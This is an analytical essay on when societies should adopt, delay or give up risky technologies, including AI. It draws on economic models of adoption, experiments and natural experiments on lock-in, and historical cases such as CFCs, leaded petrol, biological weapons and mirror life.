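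Whether to adopt at once or wait depends on the probability of harm. Below 25%, adopting at once is better, even if it cannot be undone. Above 40%, irreversible adoption has a negative average value, and most people would see that it was a bad idea. Between 25% and 40%, adopting looks worthwhile but waiting is better, so option value changes the decision in this range.

The example assumes that people learn about the harm whether or not they use the technology. If they could learn about it only by using the technology, they would know no more after waiting than before, and adopting for the second period alone would have an average value of (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = −5. They would therefore not adopt it, and waiting would be worth 0. Adopting at once would still be worth 5, even if it could not be undone, so with the same gains, losses and odds it would now be better than waiting.

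### Gradual adoption or learning by use

Two economics papers reach opposing conclusions about AI largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers of a new technology over time, however little anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, mainly explores what happens if people learn about the dangers by using the technology.

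In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that it might be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after discovering that the chatbots harm learning.

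As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and add others slowly, speeding up towards the end.

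They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the possible damage. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

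The exact numbers of years deserve little weight, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose several of the inputs for illustration. They also say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and need careful interpretation. Actual adoption has differed sharply from their ideal path. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after launch.

Acemoglu and Lensman expect companies to adopt a new technology too fast, because a company bears only part of the damage it causes. Companies may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, using AI to spread disinformation on social media could be profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but couldn't change which sectors went first. Regulators could change the order by temporarily banning the technology where it could do the most harm and allowing it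 elsewhere.

Gans's model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period rises with the number of people using the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 50 in each period. Using it in the first period has an average value of 10 − (0.3 × 50) = −5, so nobody should adopt it if they could learn nothing from using it. But if everyone uses it, they find out whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if it is. The second period is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, for a total of 2. So even someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good should try it, provided that it can be withdrawn.

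Gans compares how learning should affect first-period adoption under different assumptions. An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to outweigh the damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw the technology | If they cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
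| By laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by Economic Policy, the journal that held the discussion, goes further and concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if people can assess harms only in the real world. But Gans's own results show that an optimist who can't withdraw the technology should still hold back a little, even when people can learn about its harms only by using it.

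### How much a small trial can teach

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors. The earlier two-period example shows when that would work. Suppose people can learn about the technology only by using it, adoption is irreversible, and they try it in a tenth of the economy. If the trial is certain to reveal any danger, that tenth is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The other nine-tenths can wait for the result, so they are worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The total is 6.8, much better than the 5 from adopting everywhere at once and almost as good as the 7 from learning without adopting.

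But Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of the economy in the trial. A trial in a tenth of the economy then has a one in ten chance of revealing a real danger. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm falls only from 30% to about 28%, still too high to justify adopting the technology everywhere else. The trial is worth just 0.5. Under this assumption, the best plan is to adopt the technology in about 92% of the economy immediately.

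The disagreement is therefore about how well small tests predict large-scale effects, which probably varies by harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works well where the thing tested behaves the same way in ordinary use, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response. A school could test in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but finding out whether students who grow up with chatbots still learn to write would take years.

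Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator first decides whether developers can release an AI system at once or must test it in a restricted setting, known as a sandbox. The regulator would then use the test results to approve or withdraw the system. This would be least useful for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, since small tests would miss them.

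Learning by use also requires people to discover the danger before the harm occurs. In the two-period example they do, so they can avoid the loss of 40. If the loss itself were the first sign of danger, being able to withdraw the technology afterwards would be worth much less, and it would be worth nothing if the loss were extinction. Gans's case for faster adoption is mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he says that fears of catastrophe mostly involve future AI.

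Even with lesser harms, withdrawing a technology does not necessarily repair the damage. An article in Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Governments eventually banned both, but the bans couldn't cure people already poisoned by lead.

Withdrawal is also easier when an alternative exists. Gans warns that by the time people discover a harm, the dominant kind of AI may be so far ahead that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible. He suggests that governments fund research on several designs, including ones that few people use. Arthur proposed something similar in 1983, though he admitted that exploring many unknown technologies would be expensive too. Most of that money would go to designs that never replace the leading one, but a well-developed alternative would make the leading design much easier to give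 up if it turned out to be harmful.

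## Laboratory and natural experiments on lock-in

Arthur's model shows how a market could get stuck with a worse technology, but the history of the keyboard can't show how often this happens, because typewriter makers settled on a layout only once. Scholars still disagree about whether they chose badly, and Galbraith and Kay (2025) object to treating QWERTY as the model case of an inferior standard. Other researchers have run the same small market many times in a laboratory, or studied what cities and industries did after a large shock.

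### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest into eight parallel "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and people were assigned at random, so if the worlds ended up with different hits, neither the songs nor the kind of listener could be the reason.

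The experiment measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose alone, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The popularity gap and the differences between worlds were both greater in a version that listed the songs in order of popularity.

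Salganik and Watts later inverted the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the false ranking to new participants, in an experiment with 12,207 people (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

These experiments are better evidence of path dependence than of lock-in. Each person took part only once, so nobody could change their mind later. Participants also gained nothing from choosing the same songs as other people, whereas typists gain a great deal from knowing the same keyboard as others.

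### Escaping the worse platform

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's experiment, *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), had 80 participants, according to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked. Participants played in groups of four, with two kinds of trader in each group, like buyers and sellers. Everyone earned more by being on the same platform as traders of the other kind. For the first five rounds, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. A rival then opened, and participants could choose between the two for ten more rounds.

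In one version, each person earned 9 points a round after fees if all four used the better platform, and 7 if all four used the worse one. Someone who left the worse platform alone would earn 1. A group could get stuck because nobody wants to lose 6 points by going first. But if the others followed in the next round, the extra 2 points a round would make up for the loss after three rounds.

In 60 repetitions of Hossain and Morgan's experiment, no group got stuck on the worse platform. They concluded that "the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009). Even when the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it had 90% of the market after four rounds. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed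 mainly in quality.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian business students and found that its result was fragile. With the original payoffs, 48 students mostly chose the better platform, as before. The other 60 played with one payoff raised. In one version, a trader who was alone with both customers on the worse platform earned 19 points after the fee instead of 8. This shouldn't have affected a calculating player, because it didn't change the best response to any combination of the others' choices. Yet the better platform's share fell from more than half at first to below 30% in the last ten rounds, compared with over 80% under the original payoffs.

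The students with the raised payoff kept switching platforms, however, so they weren't locked in to the worse one. In the last set of rounds, 27% of them switched from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland think these students kept returning to choices that had once paid well. Students were also less likely to choose the better platform if the worse one had opened first. The gap was 11 percentage points under the raised payoff and 9 points under the original payoffs, though the 9-point estimate is less certain.

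### Why listeners and traders behaved differently

Hossain and Morgan's participants could work out from a table of payoffs which platform was better, and they chose again every round, so they could soon correct a mistake. Listeners in the song experiment had a single visit to choose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with only their own taste to judge them by. They could use a list of popular downloads to decide where to start, and they had no later round in which to discover what they had missed.

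People are therefore probably more likely to escape a bad start when they can see which option is better and can choose repeatedly. The experiments can't show how much each factor contributed, because the experiments also differed in group size and in what people gained by agreeing. The students in Heggedal and Helland's experiment had both advantages and still failed to settle on the better platform.

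Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan had left out some of the main causes of lock-in, including learning by use. Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, the laboratory platforms never improved with use, so a newcomer did not have to catch up with a rival's accumulated experience. Bozzo thought an experimenter could easily choose payoffs that produced lock-in quickly. That is probably true, but the experimenter would learn little about how common such payoffs are in real markets.

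### Japanese cities after the bombing

A natural experiment is an event that affects some places and spares similar ones for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to measure. It approximates rerunning an economy, which researchers cannot do. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether a large temporary shock could permanently change which cities were big.

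American bombing hit 66 Japanese cities and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical one. About 80% of the 303 cities that Davis and Weinstein studied escaped almost untouched, sometimes by luck. Cloud hid Kokura, the first target, so American crews bombed Nagasaki instead. Davis and Weinstein compared the cities' population growth during and after the war. If the damage were permanent, cities that had lost people would have grown no faster afterwards than the others.

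Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War caught up with other cities. For every 10% of its population that a city lost to bombing, relative to other cities, it regained about 10% by 1960. Allowing for growth before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Government rebuilding money had only a small effect. Hiroshima also returned to its earlier growth trend, which returning refugees can't explain because the bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population.

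Davis and Weinstein concluded that geography largely decides where cities are. A harbour or a plain is still there after a fire. But a city's recovery could also be a sign of very strong lock-in, if people went back because they expected everyone else to. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the pattern of activity across Hiroshima recovered within five years. They attribute this to the advantages of being near other people and businesses, but their model also allows a different outcome. Population figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because the old city would come back under either one.

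Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research in which West German cities recovered from bombing much as Japanese cities did, while East German cities followed a different path.

### Towns that outlived their purpose

To separate the effects of geography from those of lock-in, researchers need places that have lost their natural advantage. *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies such places at American river rapids. Boats carrying tobacco or cotton towards the Atlantic had to stop at the last rapids before the sea, where people carried the cargo overland, a practice called portage. Merchants met there and towns grew, including Richmond, Virginia. Canals and railways later made the stop unnecessary. Along the average river, counties at the rapids had 13.1% of the water-transport jobs in 1880 but only 2.6% by 1930.

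Bleakley and Lin compared these places with others in the same river basins. Areas within 15 miles of an old portage site are still much more densely settled. They put the difference at 50% to 110%, depending on whether they measured population or lights at night, but these figures are on a logarithmic scale and convert to about 65% to 200%. People and businesses became more concentrated in these towns after the portages fell out of use.

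Bleakley and Lin found little evidence that old buildings kept people at portage sites. Only a small fraction of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and that fraction is smaller at portage sites than elsewhere. They found similar results for transport links and other long-lived investments. They can't rule out some asset they didn't measure, but they think coordination is the better explanation. People want to live and trade near one another, and a family that moved alone to an equally good empty site would have no neighbours.

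This is lock-in, but it may be harmless. If another bend in the river would have been just as good a site, Richmond is an example of what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence. Bleakley and Lin suggest that geography mattered more in Japan because good sites for cities are scarcer there than in the flat American South and Midwest.

### The airport hub that moved once

The division of Germany moved the centre of air travel from Berlin to Frankfurt, which bombing might not have done. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) studied this shift in *History and industry location*. It happened after the border left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany. In their 2007 working paper, Redding and colleagues reported that Berlin had 30.8% of German air passengers in 1937 and Frankfurt 9.5%. By 1988 Berlin had 8.4% of West German passengers and Frankfurt 36.5%.

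Germany reunited in 1990, and Berlin's share drifted slightly downwards until 2002, when the data end. Berlin still seemed a suitable site, since in 2002 more passengers came from within 50 kilometres of its airports than from within 50 kilometres of Frankfurt's. Frankfurt led because so many people changed planes there. In each of the 15 other western European countries that Redding and colleagues examined, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002.

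Their explanation depends on the cost of building a hub, most of which the owner can't recover by leaving. Suppose the hub is worth 10 in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and moving it costs 4.

| Period | Value in Berlin | Value in Frankfurt | Gain from moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | 10 | 9 | None | The hub stays in Berlin |
| During division | 4 | 9 | 5 | The hub moves to Frankfurt |
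| After reunification | 10 | 9 | 1 | The hub stays in Frankfurt |

Berlin is the better site before and after division, but the hub returns only if its value in Berlin rises above 13. A milder division that lowered the hub's value in Berlin by 5 or less would not have moved it. When moving costs are high, lock-in is therefore more likely and only a severe shock can break it.

Redding and colleagues estimated that moving the hub would change passenger numbers only slightly. Even an extra 2.5 million departing passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion in total, while Berlin's planned new terminal, at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt, was expected to cost about €2 billion. Frankfurt was still Germany's largest airport in 2024, according to DLR, the German aerospace centre. The Berliner's *Airport to nowhere?* describes how Berlin's new airport, which opened in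 2020, has failed to become the global hub its backers wanted.

Chance probably helped Frankfurt become the leading airport. Before the Second World War, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about a tenth of the air traffic. In 1948 the American military made Frankfurt its main air terminal in Europe, and the airport gained a second runway during the Berlin airlift.

Bombing did far more physical damage than the division of Germany, but businesses could expect the bombing to end. The division lasted more than 40 years, and in polls in the 1980s fewer than 10% of West Germans expected reunification in their lifetimes, so airlines had good reason to invest somewhere else.

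### Fuel prices and car patents

Change can also happen without a war. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) followed car-industry patents across 80 countries over several decades. It compared companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, with those facing lower ones. It classed patents for the combustion engine as "dirty" and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as "clean".

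Aghion and colleagues found that companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also found path dependence, meaning that companies tended to keep inventing the kind of technology that they and others had worked on before. This slows the shift to clean technology at first, when most engineers know combustion engines, but it should help later, since each clean invention makes the next more likely. They therefore simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

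Fuel prices also affect every company at once, so none has to go first. But patents record inventions rather than how many people use them, and drivers still need charging points and affordable cars before they can switch.

### Applying the results to general-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and build on, such as electricity or computing. AI may well be another. The experiments suggest that four conditions affect whether people can change course.

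| Condition | Where it kept the old pattern | Where people changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Size and expected length of the shock | Japanese cities, after severe but temporary bombing | The German air hub, after a division that people expected to last |
| Sunk capital | The air hub after reunification | Laboratory platforms, which cost nothing to abandon |
| Coordination | Portage towns | Most laboratory groups, which had only four members |
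| Price | No clear case | Car companies facing expensive fuel |

The Japanese result suggests that destroying equipment does little if people still have the knowledge and the motive to rebuild. If a government shut down every data centre for a year, companies might wait and reopen them. A lasting rule that investors believed in could have more effect without destroying anything. This is only an analogy, because software, unlike a city, has no fixed location to return to.

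Users of a general-purpose technology would probably find it harder to coordinate a switch than any of the laboratory groups did. Four people can abandon a platform within a few rounds, but millions of users may depend on products that only work together, such as AI chips and the software written for them. Quality is also harder to judge. A hospital choosing an AI system has no table of payoffs, and it may follow other people's choices, as the song listeners did.

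The car patents are the closest match because they concern a technology that companies were still developing. But fuel was unusually easy to target with a price. Drivers buy it by the litre, burning it does roughly the same damage wherever they drive, and electric cars offered an alternative. A general-purpose technology can help in one industry and do harm in another, so no single price would suit every use.

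In all these cases people chose between versions of something they wanted to keep. German airlines still flew after moving their hub, and car companies still made cars after changing engines. The results are therefore much better evidence about whether a society can redirect a technology than about whether it can do without one.

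## Technologies that were refused, restricted or given up

The best evidence of whether a society can do without a technology comes from cases in which people refused one, restricted it or gave it up. One well-documented case is enough to prove that restraint is possible. But we can't tell from such cases how often people refuse, because a weapon that nobody builds may leave only a file in an archive. Suppose governments seriously consider 200 dangerous technologies, build 160 and refuse 40. If historians know about all 160 but only four of the refusals, they will put the refusal rate at about 2% (4 in 164) instead of 20%.

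A list of refused technologies can't show how common refusal is or why it happens, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. For example, if 30 of 40 refused technologies had a good substitute, and so did 120 of the 160 that went ahead, the share would be 75% in both groups, so substitutes wouldn't explain why some were refused. Someone who looked only at the 40 might wrongly conclude that substitutes make refusal easier. Accounts of famous refusals may also be inaccurate, because people retell a good story without checking it.

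### Three collections of cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has tried to collect refusals systematically. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for people who passed up a large gain from a technology because of the harm to others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, so their cases are not a random sample. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

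Geoengineering looks like the most striking refusal of the three. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion. A country that received 2% of the lowest estimated benefit would gain $20 billion a year, twice the highest estimated cost. But benefits on that scale would arrive only around the middle of the century, and a country that acted alone might anger its neighbours. Nobody has shown that the method is safe, partly because scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments.

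AI Impacts itself raises the main doubt about all three cases, which is whether anyone could have profited much from the technology. Finishing a Covid vaccine two months sooner could have saved many lives without earning its maker much more money. If so, the maker did not resist much temptation by taking longer.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace (2022) used a longer list to argue that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them are weaker than most people think. For example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.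 This delay suggests that economic pressure can be weak, but it isn't a case of restraint, since nobody decided to leave penicillin alone. Grace's list also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with the comment "or maybe these just aren't useful".

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled the broadest list, with about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need much more analysis. The selection he published in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

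The examples include both restraint and other kinds of delay. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about 5,000 years because nobody had thought of it. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but a simpler explanation is that petrol cars could travel much further.

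Maas also warns against the reverse error. When a government abandons a weapon because of its risks, people often assume afterwards that the weapon would never have worked. He thinks this makes restraint seem rarer than it is. Both errors are easiest to avoid when good records survive from the time of the decision.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made Japan the most famous example of a country refusing a technology in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Japanese armies fought with large numbers of guns in the late sixteenth century. Perrin argued that under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1603, the Japanese almost entirely gave up guns for more than 200 years. He thought this proved that people can control technology. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine enjoyed the story but doubted that the example of a closed, feudal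 country in a long peace could prove so much (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979).

Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up the gun, according to Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers kept guns throughout the Tokugawa period, mainly to hunt and to scare boars and deer away from crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them the next year.

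The Japanese largely gave up shooting one another. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and protesting villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Enomoto adds that Japan's strict modern gun laws come from the Allied occupation after 1945, not from the shoguns.

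Perrin was right that gunmaking shrank. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most a few hundred a year by about 1700. Japanese guns eventually fell far behind foreign ones, and Dafoe's argument about competition relies on this part of the story. But Japan's farmers had more guns than its soldiers, so the case is poor evidence that people can give up a weapon they know how to make.

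### Two worldwide phase-outs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade.

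They soon went further, and rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The rich countries helped pay for the change, and members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Scientists were able to detect the best-known breach because CFCs mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

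Leaded petrol took much longer to remove. In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. They knew that ethanol also worked, but the company could not patent it. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The makers suspended sales the next year but resumed them after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Drivers went on burning leaded petrol for half a century.

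American companies began to sell unleaded petrol widely in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Health concerns then led to tighter limits on lead, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it to drivers, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

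### Biological weapons and nuclear warheads

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It allows protective research, such as work on vaccines, and has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.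 AI Impacts considers it the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people condemn.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is regularly updated, estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals shrank by 83%, from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended.

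The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available for use rose by 141, so the number of retired warheads must have fallen by about 285. Roughly 2,440 retired warheads remain, and at that rate they would be gone in eight or nine years. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks weapons, expects new warheads to outpace dismantling soon, which would make the total rise again.

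A country that reduces its arsenal can also rebuild it. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990 and is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

### Nuclear power

Germany's 17 reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government closed eight of them and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut down on 15 April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted the gas supply. The owners are now dismantling the plants, so a future government that wanted nuclear power would probably have to build new ones.

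Like Germany, Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, but it left many of them intact and has restarted more than a dozen since 2015. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. Germany and Japan differed as much in what owners did with the closed plants as in what voters thought of the technology. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law on leaving nuclear power, and American regulators allowed a closed plant in Michigan to return to operation.

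Restrictions can also make a technology less attractive. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer of them and learned less about building them cheaply. Regulators had little reason to relent, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something useful. The restrictions are therefore part of the reason nuclear power looks uncompetitive today, and current prices alone don't show how competitive it could have been without them.

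### Edited embryos and mirror life

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. By 2015 leading scientists had agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly approved. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

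He Jiankui had edited the embryos to try to protect the children from HIV, which their fathers had. Sperm washing could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus, so the families took a serious risk for very little medical benefit. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The public learned of the births from a journalist's investigation and He's own announcement, and a more discreet scientist might have kept them secret. No one has announced another birth from an edited embryo, but in 2025 at least two American companies said they planned to research embryo editing.

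Scientists are now trying to stop one technology, mirror life, before it exists. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror organisms would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread among people, animals and plants.

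Refusing to create mirror bacteria should mean giving up unusually little. Their main practical use would be to make mirror-image molecules for medicine, and WHO notes that chemists could probably make enough of those without the bacteria. The UN's scientific advisers consider the molecules themselves low-risk, according to a brief quoted by UNU. Creating mirror life also seems to be at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms, although the EU, the United States and China all funded such projects in the past, some as recently as 2019.

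So far the refusal to make mirror bacteria is mostly voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that major scientific bodies have not imposed one. As a next step, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and pledges by scientists and funders. An article in Think Global Health argues that self-restraint won't be enough, because once mirror bacteria become feasible it will be hard to stop a determined person from making them. Researchers might at least notice a breach, since it may now be possible to detect mirror life, according to *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026).

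### The cases side by side

| Technology | What people stopped | Who decided | Substitute | How others could see a breach | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Most production, and most use against people | Shoguns, lords and villages | Other weapons, and less need for any | Village registers | Yes, as weapons, from the 1840s |
| CFCs | Production and nearly all use | Governments, by treaty | Yes, soon after the treaty | Measuring the air | Briefly and illegally |
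| Leaded petrol | Use in road vehicles | National governments | Yes, from the start | Testing fuel | No |
| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling | Governments, by treaty | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Defectors and accidents | The Soviet Union never stopped |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Use | Government and parliament | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Nobody could hide a power plant | No, though Japan restarted reactors |
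| Germline editing | Pregnancies, but not all research | Scientists and governments | Usually, such as screening embryos | Mostly announcements and leaks | One known breach, three children |
| Nuclear warheads | Possession of about 58,000 | Mainly American, Soviet and Russian leaders | The warheads they kept | Inspections of missiles and bombers, until 2020 | Usable stockpiles are rising |
| Mirror life | Attempts to create it | Scientists and funders | Chemical synthesis | Perhaps new detection methods | It has never existed |

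In most rows, people stopped production or use while some research continued. Mirror life is the exception, because its opponents want to stop the work before anyone makes a complete organism. The two worldwide phase-outs also had good substitutes and breaches that outsiders could measure. That fits the idea that substitutes and detection help, but leaded petrol is a reason not to overstate it, since it had both in the 1920s and governments allowed it anyway.

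### Does restraint work only for useless technologies?

Societies have given up valuable technologies, so sceptics can explain many refusals, but not all, by saying that the technology wasn't worth much. CFCs kept food cold all over the world, most cars once ran on leaded petrol, and Germany shut down reactors that had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity.

The claim is more plausible if it concerns how much better a technology is than its best substitute. If a coolant is worth 100 to a manufacturer and its replacement is worth 95, the manufacturer loses only 5 by giving it up, however useful it was. This explains why companies accepted the end of CFCs. But deciding to restrict a technology can also lead companies to develop a substitute. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 because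 it expected regulation. If governments had waited for a good substitute before acting, they might have waited a long time.

Nuclear power is harder to fit into even this version. AI Impacts estimates that restricting it sometimes costs a country tens of billions of dollars and causes thousands of deaths a year, largely because coal pollutes the air. But the harm was spread over many people, most of whom didn't know they were affected. Restraint may therefore depend less on how useful a technology is to society than on how much decision-makers would gain from it.

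Usefulness is also partly a matter of opinion. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and some argued that developing them would only show poorer countries a cheap way to kill millions. That was a good reason for the United States to stop, but Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear weapons, reached the opposite conclusion and spent heavily on biological ones. The American decision is therefore weak evidence that biological weapons are useless.

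Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it, even though the weapons are widely seen as useful. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that governments started or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb. Many of these countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead, but Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, gave up its programme in the 1960s.

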